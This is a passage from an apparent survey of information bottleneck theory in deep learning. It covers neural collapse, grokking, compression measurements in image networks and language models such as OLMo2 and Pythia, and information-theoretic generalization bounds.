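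Clustering can also happen without the activation function's flat ends. A version of the network with no activation functions still lost information, because it squeezed its inputs into fewer dimensions, where they formed several clusters. A version with ReLU hardly compressed at all, because many inputs gathered at zero but others spread out along the positive side, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

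These results explain the earlier measurements. In a network without noise, the binned information equals the entropy of the bins. This entropy falls as the activity gathers in fewer bins, so it measures clustering. In the noisy networks, binned entropy and the true I(X;T) had different values but rose and fell together.

Binned entropy fails as a measure of clustering in wide layers. In the convolutional network, even two bins per unit gave nearly every one of the 10,000 digits its own pattern, so the entropy stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits. Measuring distances between the patterns did show clustering, since after one epoch digits of the same class were clearly closer together in the last two layers than digits of different classes. Estimating the true information in a wide noisy layer is no easier, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units, as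 Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out.

### Neural collapse

The extreme form of this clustering appears when training continues after the network has classified all its training examples correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named it neural collapse and described four changes in the last hidden layer:

1. The activity for each training example moves towards the average for its class, until the variation within classes is negligible.
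2. The class averages end up at equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible.
3. The final classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's decision comes down to choosing the class with the nearest average.

The arrangement in the second point is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is −1/(C − 1). With two classes the averages point in opposite directions, with three they form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. Because all the angles are equal, the average for border collies in a fully collapsed layer is as far from the average for golden retrievers as from the average for teapots.

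Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks across three standard designs and seven image datasets, and kept the best learning rate for each of the 21 combinations. All 21 moved towards collapse. From the point where training errors vanished to the end of training, accuracy on new images rose in 18 of them. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, and the largest loss was 2.7 points, on ImageNet. Collapse and better accuracy tended to occur together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

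The definition also refers only to the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a network whose activity did not collapse on new images. It also reports several settings where more collapse on the training data coincided with worse results on new data or new tasks.

Another geometric measure is a layer's local rank, a count of dimensions that Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024) defined in *Learning to Compress* as the average number of independent directions in which a small change to the input changes the layer's activity. Local rank fell late in training in every layer of small networks trained on artificial data and on MNIST. They proved that at least one layer has a low local rank, but only in networks that have reached the best possible solution of an idealized training problem. They linked local rank exactly to information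 only for Gaussian variables, where each critical value of β adds a dimension to the best code.

### Collapse, the bottleneck and grokking

Some networks fit their training data early, perform badly on new data for a long time and then improve sharply. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue that grokking and Tishby's compression phase have the same source, a late fall in the variance within classes. Let V be that variance in the last hidden layer, averaged over all possible inputs, after rescaling the layer so that its largest activity has length 1. Their argument has four steps:

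1. A small V limits the surplus information, meaning what the layer holds about the input beyond the label. With noise of standard deviation σ on the rescaled layer, I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V/(2σ² ln 2) bits. For V = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, that is at most 1.44 bits.
2. A small V also limits errors on new data. If a class average lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary with another class, the chance of mistaking the first class for the second is at most V/(V + m²). When m² is nine times V, this is 10 per cent.
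3. The variance measured on the training examples is close to V if there are enough examples. The gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number per class, but it can be large for networks with large weights.
4. Gradient descent with weight decay, the penalty on large weights, brings the training variance down, but possibly long after it has fitted the data.

For the last step, they derive two training times. With step size η, weight decay λ and small targets ε₁ for the loss and ε₂ for how closely the last two layers' weights must balance, the times are proportional to

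(1/η) · log(1/ε₁) for fitting the data, and

(1/(ηλ)) · log(1/ε₂) for collapse.

Making the weight decay ten times weaker makes the second time ten times longer and leaves the first unchanged.

The first three steps hold quite generally. The fourth assumes a squared-error loss, suitable starting weights, a first hidden layer with at least as many units as there are training examples, and later layers that don't widen. It also requires an activation function whose slope never gets close to zero, which excludes tanh and ordinary ReLU. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the time collapse takes, so the delay that defines grokking is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it.

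The evidence for the delay comes from experiments, which go beyond these assumptions. Sakamoto and Sato trained a ReLU network with 200 units per hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST digits, with starting weights eight times their usual size to induce grokking. The variance within classes fell when accuracy on new digits rose, not when the network fitted the training digits, and stronger weight decay brought both changes forward. The estimated surplus information also fell, although somewhat later than the variance when weight decay was strong. Some of these estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Sakamoto and Sato leave out modular arithmetic, the task most grokking research has focused on, because they consider it closer to regression than to classification.

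Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, studied modular arithmetic and found that clustering began while the network was still memorizing. Sakamoto and Sato reply that the measure used there divides the variance within classes by the distance between class averages, so it falls as soon as fitting pushes the classes apart. That could explain the difference in timing. But Han and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty against clustering, and these generalized as well as networks trained without it. This is compatible with the bound in step 2, which shows that tight clusters are sufficient for low error if the class averages are on the correct side of the boundaries, but not that they are necessary.

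### Low information without clusters

The bound on surplus information also works in one direction only. Tight clusters imply little surplus information at a fixed noise level, but little information doesn't imply tight clusters. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, separate the two with a toy model. An encoder places each input at a point in a plane, scattered around the centre of its class with variance s in each direction. It then adds noise with variance n. The surplus information is

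I(X;T) − I(T;Y) = log₂(1 + s/n) bits,

if each class's points follow a bell curve. It depends only on the ratio of s to n, whereas the clusters are tight only if both are small. In the examples below, the class centres themselves have a variance of 1 in each direction.

| Scatter s | Noise n | Clusters | Surplus information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | overlapping | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | tight | 0.01 |
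| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | very tight | 6.7 |

The first two encoders keep the same small amount of information about the input, one by adding a lot of noise and the other by clustering inputs of the same class. The third has the tightest clusters but keeps the most information, because its noise is too weak to hide the small differences that remain between inputs.

To compare the two kinds of compression in real networks, Adilova and colleagues needed networks with finite information. One of the two kinds they used had continuous dropout, which multiplies each unit's activity by a random number from a bell curve centred on 1. This noise vanishes wherever the activity is zero, so the information could be infinite. An earlier proof covered ReLU, and they proved that the information is also finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, provided that the inputs have a bounded probability density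 and lie within a bounded region. Near inputs where such a network's output is zero, the output shrinks no faster than some power of the distance to those inputs, which is slow enough to keep the information finite.

The other kind was trained with the conditional entropy bottleneck, in which the network learns how much noise to add and is penalized for surplus information. The researchers trained about 500 models of both kinds, with eight architectures on five datasets of images and text, and compared them at the end of training. Networks with tighter clusters usually held more information. The rank correlation between the looseness of the clusters and the information was −0.75 on the training data for the bottleneck networks and −0.46 for the dropout networks. The relationship was nonlinear, and some networks with similarly tight clusters held very different amounts of information.

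The toy model can account for both this result and the seemingly opposite one from Goldfeld and colleagues. They fixed the noise and let training change the scatter, so tighter clusters meant less information. In the bottleneck networks, a stronger penalty on information leads to more noise, which lowers the information and loosens the clusters. The explanation fits the dropout networks less well, because the researchers fixed the dropout level for each design and varied a reward or penalty for clustering.

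The relationship between clustering and information could also reverse. In three sets of dropout networks, one trained on CIFAR-100 and two on photographs of house numbers, the correlations were −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. The sets also differed in how well they fitted the training data and generalized. Adilova and colleagues conjecture that generalization is a confounder, affecting both clustering and information and so making them appear directly related. They haven't tested this, and three sets that differ in several ways can't isolate the effect of generalization. The information in the dropout networks is also an estimate, and a different estimator might change the correlations.

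## What large networks and language models show

The network in which Tishby reported two phases had a few hundred weights and 4,096 possible inputs. Modern image networks have millions of weights, and language models have billions. Because mutual information is hard to estimate in wide layers, researchers replace I(X;T) with a quantity that is easier to calculate, and whether they find compression depends partly on which quantity they choose.

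### Image networks

One substitute for I(X;T) is based on comparing the images in a batch with one another. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy*, took batches of 100 images and scored how similar each pair's activity was in a layer, from 0 to 1. The scores form a 100 × 100 matrix. Its eigenvalues, divided by 100, add up to 1, so we can calculate an entropy from them as if they were probabilities. If all the images produce the same activity, the entropy is 0. If no two are alike, it is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and if they form ten equal, tight clusters far apart, it is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Combining a layer's matrix with one for the input images gives the substitute for I(X;T).

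The researchers followed VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, as it learned to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. On the training images, several layers went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase. On test images, the fitting phase was still clear, but only the output layer compressed. If the network had learned to ignore irrelevant details in general, its hidden layers should have compressed new images too. Training is commonly stopped once accuracy on held-out images stops improving. In a smaller network trained on MNIST, this could end training before several layers had begun to compress.

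Computing the similarity scores requires a distance scale. For each layer, Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the scale at which the matrix of scores best matched the class labels. This makes their measure especially sensitive to clustering by class, and the compression they found may be mostly such clustering.

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, kept the standard definition of mutual information but shrank the data before estimating it. They trained a five-layer convolutional network with internal noise on MNIST and reduced each image and each layer's activity to four numbers. The method worked well on artificial images for which they knew the true mutual information. They also proved that, in unfavourable cases, this reduction can destroy all the relevant information. Four numbers may well be too few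 for MNIST, since earlier work estimated that its digits vary in 12 or 13 dimensions.

They found no clear large-scale compression phase. Layers went through several rounds of fitting and compression, and the number of rounds seemed to differ between layers. The first switch to compression came when the loss began to fall faster, whereas in Tishby's account compression starts once the loss has almost stopped falling.

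Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided estimating mutual information and asked how much of a layer's own input a decoder can reconstruct from its output. They tested nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

1. Run 40,000 images through the trained network and, at each layer, cut one small patch per image out of whatever the layer receives.
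2. Apply the layer to the patches.
3. Fit a linear decoder that reconstructs each patch from the layer's output.
4. On patches from 8,000 other images, measure the share of the variance that the decoder recovers.
5. Repeat with random weights in that one layer.

In seven of the nine networks, the share of the input that the decoder recovered fell from nearly 100 per cent in the first layer to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. Much of this fall follows from the shape of the network, although it looks like the steady loss of information that Tishby described. A layer with 100 outputs can't pass on everything about patches that vary in 800 directions. For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues divided the number of directions that account for 98 per cent of the patches' variance by the number of outputs. The higher this ratio,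 the less the decoder recovered, with correlations from −0.55 to −0.91 in the networks that had enough layers to analyse. Depth was a much less consistent predictor. Four layers of the ResNet50 network have exactly the same dimensions, yet the decoder recovered 52, 85, 52 and 38 per cent of their inputs, at ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 respectively.

Adding four networks trained on smaller images brought the comparison to 13, and the effect of training varied among them. In ten, trained layers preserved less of their input than random ones on average, but in eight of those ten the difference was under 3 percentage points. The average effect ranged from a loss of 10 points in AlexNet to a gain of 4 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. A small average can hide larger effects that cancel out. In ResNet50, giving a random layer the directions that the trained layer responds to raised recovery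 of the input by 3.5 points. Copying only the relative strengths of those responses lowered it by 2.1 points, and copying how often each unit is active lowered it by 2.2.

This comparison can't rule out compression across the whole network, because the trained and random versions of a layer both receive patches from the trained layers before it, and whatever those layers discarded is already missing. Strong compression in earlier layers can make a later layer look better at preserving its input. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the decoder recovered 98 per cent when the network had learned the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 75 per cent when it had learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Averaged across the network, the gap between the two tasks was the same with random weights, so it came from the patches. Patches sorted into ten classes are probably easier to reconstruct because they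 vary in fewer directions, as neural collapse would predict.

### A language model in the information plane

In the most ambitious test so far, *Learning is Forgetting*, Henry Conklin and colleagues argue that training a large language model is lossy compression. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, every layer computes a list of numbers from the current token and those before it, and the model uses the last layer's list to predict the next token.

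Sorting each unit's activity into bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, would take far too much memory for a model with 64 layers of 5,120 units. The researchers used a softer form of binning, called soft entropy:

1. Rescale each list of numbers to length 1, which turns it into a point on a sphere in a space of many dimensions. Only its direction is left.
2. Scatter 100 reference points over the sphere at random.
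3. Divide each activity among the reference points, giving larger shares to those in similar directions. The shares add up to 1.
4. Average the shares over all positions in the text sample, and calculate the entropy of the result. Dividing by the logarithm of 100 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Do the same for each group of positions with the same label, such as every occurrence of the word "river". The mutual information is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within the groups.
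6. Average over all layers.

The labels have to stand in for the whole input, because most long passages occur only once. In the simplest case, X is the current token and Y is the next one. The researchers also used pairs, triples and quadruples of tokens (bigrams, trigrams and quadgrams), with the same width for X and Y. The sample was 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens each from C4, a large collection of web pages.

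They then measured snapshots of OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish versions from throughout training. In the model with 7 billion weights, information about both the current and the next token rose at first. As the loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token stayed about the same. With triples and quadruples, both quantities fell. Other models followed this pattern only in part:

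| Model | Weights, billions | After the initial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 7 and 32 | compresses and approaches the limit |
| OLMo2 | 1 | oscillates and drifts slowly away from the limit |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | compresses somewhat but doesn't approach the limit |
| Pythia | 1.4 | compresses |
| Pythia | 6.9 | still expanding late in training |

The researchers suggest that the smallest OLMo2 model has too few weights for the 4 trillion tokens it was trained on, and that the larger Pythia model wasn't trained for long enough, at about 300 billion tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Testing them would require varying model size and the amount of training data separately.

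The researchers also compared information measures from 47 finished models in six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The ratio I(Y;T)/I(X;T), which they called a model's optimality, had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the scores. For I(X;T) alone the correlation was −0.38, so models that kept less information about the current token tended to do better. For I(Y;T) alone it was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

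### What the ratio measures

With single-token labels, I(X;T) measures only the information the activity carries about the current token. Keeping a perfect record of the previous 500 tokens as well would not raise a model's I(X;T). The figure of −0.38 therefore doesn't show that better models forget more of the text. In the researchers' breakdown, a smaller share of the information in better models concerned the current token and a larger share concerned the one to three tokens before it, which suggests a shift from the word to its surroundings. The labels in this breakdown still cover only local context, so anything a model keeps about the rest of the 512 tokens falls into an unexplained remainder.

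The limit is also looser than the one in Tishby's theory. *Learning is Forgetting* uses the line I(Y;T) = I(X;T), on which every bit about the input supplies a full bit about the output. The true information curve usually lies below that line. In the spam example, no code could supply more than 0.65 bits per bit kept, so even a perfect code would have had an optimality of at most 0.65. A language model's ratio can fall short of 1 because the model keeps irrelevant details or because the next word is uncertain, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between these causes. The line is also not a strict limit for short labels. The data processing inequality applies to everything the model has read, and the model's activity can carry information about the next token from text before the current token. Some of the estimates for quadruples cross the line, which the researchers attribute to sparse data.

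The absolute numbers mean little because they depend on the text sample and the number of reference points, and they don't account for the length of each vector. The researchers present them as estimates for comparing models on the same data, and they are fairly reliable for that purpose. The 7-billion-weight model showed the same two phases with 50 reference points instead of 100, and on two other collections of text. But an average over all layers can't show whether some layers compress while others expand.

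The link between the ratio and performance is only a correlation, as in Huang and colleagues' study of text compression. Models from the same family share data and training methods, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. The ratio is a weaker guide to performance than the ability to predict text, which was much more closely linked to test scores in their study, though with other models and benchmarks. The ratio didn't predict how well models follow precise instructions (a correlation of 0.07). Information in a model's activity about which of two answers people prefer had the highest correlation with average scores (0.76), so the kind of information a model keeps may matter more than the amount.

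### Compression and expansion in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), including Shwartz-Ziv, examined each layer separately. They used an entropy like that of Wickstrøm and colleagues but compared the tokens of a single text instead of the images in a batch. This entropy is low when the tokens' activity lies mostly in a few directions and high when it spreads over many.

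In Pythia models, this entropy dropped in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models. Texts with many repeated tokens lowered the entropy further, as expected of a measure of redundancy. BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, showed no such dip. Four image models trained in various ways also lacked it, but AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, had one. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict what comes next causes the dip.

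The best middle layer was also more useful than the last one, beating it by between 2 and 16 per cent on average across 32 tasks such as sorting texts by topic. The valley may not be the reason, because Mamba, a language model of a different design, has a fairly flat entropy curve and its middle layers also beat its last layer. Mamba too is trained to predict the next token, so that kind of training doesn't always produce a deep valley.

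The evidence on whether low entropy helps is mixed. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of intermediate layers in Llama3-8B and performance on MMLU. But Skean and colleagues found that a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning had higher entropy than the ordinary version.

Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies across inputs, gives nearly the opposite picture of the middle layers. Emily Cheng and colleagues, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), found that it peaks in the middle layers of trained language models. The peak is much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models. Researchers could identify grammar and meaning fairly well from the activity of later layers, but poorly from layers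 before the peak. According to *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), intrinsic dimension generally grows in all layers during training. A layer's dimension also had a correlation of 0.85 with how well its activity predicted people's brain scans.

A valley in entropy and a peak in intrinsic dimension can occur together. A cigar-shaped cloud of points has low entropy because nearly all its variance lies along one line, but it still has three dimensions. Entropy gives most weight to the largest differences in activity, whereas intrinsic dimension also counts small ones. In addition, one of the two studies compares tokens within a text, while the other compares many separate inputs. Neither measure is I(X;T), so we can't conclude from a deeper valley that a model has lost information, or from a higher peak that it has kept more.

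### Residual connections and the final output

The design of these models makes it hard to lose information. In most of them, each layer has residual connections, which add the layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input. A layer that receives x passes on x + f(x), and later layers can often still use x. Wickstrøm and colleagues left networks with residual connections out of their study because information need not fall from layer to layer in such networks. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) say in *What do your logits know?* that residual connections tend to inhibit compression.

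This need not conflict with Skean and colleagues' finding, which traced the entropy valley to the steps at which the model adds the two parts together, because entropy can fall there without any loss of information. Adding the same very large vector to every token's activity would bring their entropy measure close to zero, since all the tokens would point in almost the same direction. A decoder that knew the vector could subtract it and recover the original activity.

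Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how much irrelevant information reaches the output. They showed pictures of simple coloured objects to three models that handle both images and text, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Before answering, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The researchers trained linear classifiers and regressions, known as probes, to read other facts about the picture from the model's internal activity or from its highest scores. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models have between 33 and 41 layers, so "two scores per layer" means about 70 scores.

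| Information given to the probe | Size of the object in question, % correct | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50 | 2.00 |
| The scores for "yes" and "no" | 56 | 1.78 |
| Two scores per layer | 81 | 1.27 |
| Fifteen scores per layer | 87 | 0.84 |
| Activity of the best hidden layer | 89 | 0.60 |

The scores for "yes" and "no" contain little information beyond the answer and what affects it, such as how blurred the picture is. A moderately larger set of scores reveals the object's size almost as well as the hidden layers do. Probes could also recover properties that weren't mentioned in the question, though less accurately than those that were. They could still partly do this with only the top 20 scores, which many commercial services let users see, so a model's output can leak private details of a picture.

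These results are compatible with the path of the OLMo2 models because the measurements differ in resolution. A hundred reference points capture only broad differences in direction, while a probe can combine many small ones. A model's activity may therefore become more tightly clustered at the coarse scale and still contain fine details that are irrelevant to its answer. A probe can show that those details are present, but not whether the model uses them.

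It also isn't obvious which details are irrelevant. The bottleneck needs a fixed Y, and Fedzechkina and colleagues ask what Y should be for a general-purpose model, whose user may next want a caption or ask about the sphere's size. These models compress poorly if Y is only the one-word answer, but keeping the size could be worthwhile if Y covers everything the user might ask later. The model could also get the size from the picture again when asked.

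## Whether compression explains generalization

Tishby and Zaslavsky argued in 2015 that a network must compress to do well on new data. From 2017, Tishby's lectures included a formula for how much each bit of compression helps.

### One bit for twice the data

Call the difference between a network's error rate on new data and on its training data the gap. According to the formula, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

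gap² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m).

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, explain the reasoning for a yes/no task:

1. If a learner picks one of N rules fixed in advance, the square of the gap is at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2m). This is the Occam bound in the version that allows training errors.
2. A rule gives every possible input a yes or a no. With K possible inputs there are 2ᴷ rules, far too many for the bound to be of use with photographs.
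3. A layer sorts the inputs into groups. The input has about 2^H(X) typical values, and each group contains about 2^H(X|T) of them, so there are about 2^I(X;T) groups.
4. The later layers only have to give each group a yes or a no. That leaves 2^(2^I(X;T)) rules, and the logarithm of this number is about 2^I(X;T). (The natural logarithm is 0.69 times that, which the formula rounds up.)

MNIST has 60,000 training images. With δ at 5 per cent and a layer that keeps 10 bits, the right-hand side is (1,024 + 3)/120,000 ≈ 0.0086. Taking the square root limits the gap to about 9 percentage points. With 20 bits the right-hand side is 8.7, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1. The same is true for any layer that keeps more than about 17 bits. Removing one bit tightens the bound roughly as much as doubling the training set.

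*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) traces a mistake in step 3 to the treatment of rare inputs. Suppose that one input occurs 99 per cent of the time, and that a huge number of rare inputs share the remaining 1 per cent equally. The entropy can be only 1 bit even with more than 2⁹⁰ rare inputs. If the layer copies its input, I(X;T) is also 1 bit, and with a million examples the formula limits the gap to 0.16 percentage points. But a network that memorizes its examples and guesses on everything else will make no training errors and get about 0.5 per cent of new cases wrong, because it will almost never meet the same rare input twice.

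Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a corrected version in which the exponent is 6H(X)/ε, where ε is the largest acceptable gap. They also show that the division by ε is unavoidable. Even with an entropy of 2 bits, some tasks need about 2¹⁰⁰ examples to bring the gap down to 1 per cent.

Galloway and colleagues tested Tishby's formula on infinitely wide networks, for which they could calculate upper and lower bounds on I(X;T). They trained thousands of models to tell two kinds of image apart. At the chosen δ, the formula should have held for about 95 per cent of them. It held for all models on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, and for 94 per cent on satellite images, but for only 59 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 45 per cent on photographs of house numbers. For the most accurate models, the formula usually held, and its limit was sometimes close to the actual generalization gap. One CIFAR-10 model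 had a gap of 5.6 points and a limit of 7.6. The failures were concentrated among models that did badly on new images, which a useful guarantee should be able to identify.

### An encoder that memorizes

Even with step 3 corrected, the argument has a more basic problem. It assumes that the groups don't depend on the training examples, but a network learns its groups from those examples.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues illustrate this with a yes/no task in which half the answers are yes. Their encoder (the part of the network up to T) outputs the correct label for every training input and "no" for every other input. On the training data it keeps one bit and predicts the label perfectly, which makes it an ideal bottleneck. Over all possible inputs it keeps even less, since nearly all produce the same output. With 60,000 examples and 1 bit, Tishby's formula limits the gap to 0.6 percentage points,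 but the real gap is about 50 points. *Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology* (2024) describes a variant whose constant output for unseen inputs is always wrong.

The formula counts the ways to label the groups but not the ways to form them. The Occam bound fails for the same reason when someone chooses the coding language after seeing the data. The earlier guarantees by Shamir and colleagues do cover learned codes, but Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that these guarantees contain a constant larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input. A learner would have to see nearly every possible input several times to benefit from the guarantees.

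Compression isn't sufficient for generalization, and invertible networks show that it isn't necessary in hidden layers either. i-RevNet, which Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues introduced in 2018, classifies ImageNet photographs about as well as similar ordinary networks, yet the photograph can be recovered exactly from any layer before the final classifier, so I(X;T) stays at its maximum in those layers. This contradicts the claim that good networks must compress, but not Tishby's formula, which only sets an upper limit on the generalization gap. The actual gap can be far smaller. i-RevNet's final classifier does discard information, but every classifier does, whether or not it generalizes well. Saxe and colleagues had already found ordinary networks that generalized without measured compression in their hidden layers.

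### Charging for the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument in two stages. They began with an encoder that doesn't depend on the training examples, for instance because engineers trained it on a different dataset. Apart from constants and factors that grow slowly with m, the gap is then at most

√((I(X;T|Y) + 1) / m).

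I(X;T|Y) is the surplus information, I(X;T) − I(T;Y). A layer can reduce this surplus to zero without losing information about the label, which is impossible for I(X;T). The surplus also enters the formula directly rather than as an exponent. With 60,000 examples and 20 surplus bits, the formula gives about 0.02, although the constants in the full theorem make the actual bound higher.

For an encoder φ that the network learns from its training set S, they proved a limit of the form

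√((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / m).

The new term, I(φ;S), measures how much the encoder reveals about the training set. The memorizing encoder reveals at least one bit per example, so this term grows as fast as m and the guarantee disappears, as it should.

The limit applies to every layer, so the layer with the smallest sum gives the best guarantee. At the input, the encoder does nothing, so it reveals nothing, but the surplus information is highest. Deeper layers usually hold less surplus information but depend on more trained weights.

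The theorem assumes independent examples, a loss that can't exceed some maximum, and a finite number of possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. Coarser bins lower the measured information, but the theorem adds a penalty for the resulting change in the network's loss. An analyst therefore can't improve the guarantee just by choosing convenient bins, whereas the choice of bins could affect the results in the dispute over the compression phase. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling these two terms is one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

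In their main experiment, they trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the design, batch size and weight decay. The sum of the two terms at the best layer correlated at 0.85 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.71 for surplus information alone. By rank correlation, however, plain I(X;T) averaged over the layers did almost as well as the sum (0.85 compared with 0.86). In a smaller experiment, they held I(X;T) near a fixed value in 216 networks. No measure predicted the gap well, and adding the encoder term raised the correlation only from 0.38 to 0.41. Since settings such as weight decay may affect both information and generalization, none of these correlations shows that compression improves performance.

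### Information in the weights

The encoder term belongs to a separate line of research on how much a network's weights W reveal about its training set. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved the central result in 2017, which *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* states as

average gap ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / m),

where σ describes how widely the loss varies. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ can be set to ½. If the weights contain 1,000 bits (693 in natural units) about a training set of 60,000 examples, the average gap is at most 7.6 percentage points.

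Information in the weights and information in the activations are different quantities. I(S;W) measures how well someone with the final weights could reconstruct the training set, while I(X;T) measures how well someone with a layer's activity could reconstruct the input that produced it. A lookup table of memorized answers has a very high I(S;W) and a very low I(X;T). An invertible network with random, untrained weights has the highest possible I(X;T) but an I(S;W) of zero, and its generalization gap is zero on average because its weights don't depend on the training set.

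Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto applied the information bottleneck to a network's weights in 2018. According to Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun's summary of this work in *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), flat minima limit the information in the weights, which in turn limits the information in the activations. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Adding a little noise to the weights then does little harm, and noisy weights hold less information about the training set. The activations computed from them are also noisy, so they hold less information too.

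The link to activations depends on that noise being present, and there is no such noise for someone who knows the exact weights of a finished network. Tishby's diffusion argument had the same weakness. Flatness is also a doubtful measure. Qi (2026) notes in *Conjugate Learning Theory* that networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in flatness.

Another of Achille and Soatto's results, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, use as motivation, gives a reason to want compressed activations that has nothing to do with the gap. Let N be a nuisance, something that affects the input but is unrelated to the label, such as the lighting in a photograph. If T keeps all the information about the label, then

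I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y).

Suppose each image shows one of ten equally common digits, so the label takes 3.3 bits. A layer that keeps 5 bits in total, including all 3.3 bits about the label, can hold at most 1.7 bits about the lighting, the thickness of the pen and everything else unrelated to the digit.

### From short descriptions to small gaps

Yang and colleagues connect Kawaguchi's encoder term to description length through a chain of inequalities:

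I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(W) ≤ average code length of the weights.

The encoder can't contain more information about the training set than its own entropy. The weights determine the encoder, so they have at least as much entropy, and no code for the weights can be shorter on average than their entropy. A short description of the model therefore limits how much its encoder can have memorized. However, a model whose encoder has memorized little may still need a long description, and a short description doesn't limit the surplus information in the activations.

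Yang and colleagues estimate the description length of the weights using the regret of the prequential code, in which a network predicts each batch of labels before training on it. The regret is the length of that code minus the number of bits the finished network needs to encode the same labels. They prove that the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the weights under a code suited to the weights that this training procedure tends to produce.

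The proof assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who knew the inputs, the weights and the training procedure. Nobody can check this directly for a real network. According to Yang and colleagues, the assumption fails if the network underfits. It also fails under strong memorization, the case the encoder term was meant to handle.

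They also derive a guarantee for new data, but it can't exclude any outcome. It concerns a pool of m + n examples, split at random into m for training and n for testing, and it excludes only results that a random split would produce with a probability below some threshold. The worst result is a network that is right on every training example and wrong on all n test examples. If there are C possible splits, the probability that exactly those n examples land in the test set is 1/C. The threshold is 1/C multiplied by two factors no larger than 1, so the guarantee never excludes even the worst result. The 1/C appears in the threshold because the derivation counts the length of a description of the split itself. Their version for randomized training also counts this length and excludes nothing for the same reason.

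Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, using the same range of settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues, and 99 on CIFAR-100. The table shows how well each quantity predicted the generalization gap on CIFAR-10.

| Quantity | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error rate | Rank correlation with gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
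| Surplus information, lowest layer value | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Surplus information plus encoder term, best layer | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The correlations for regret were also at least 0.9 on CIFAR-100. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length.

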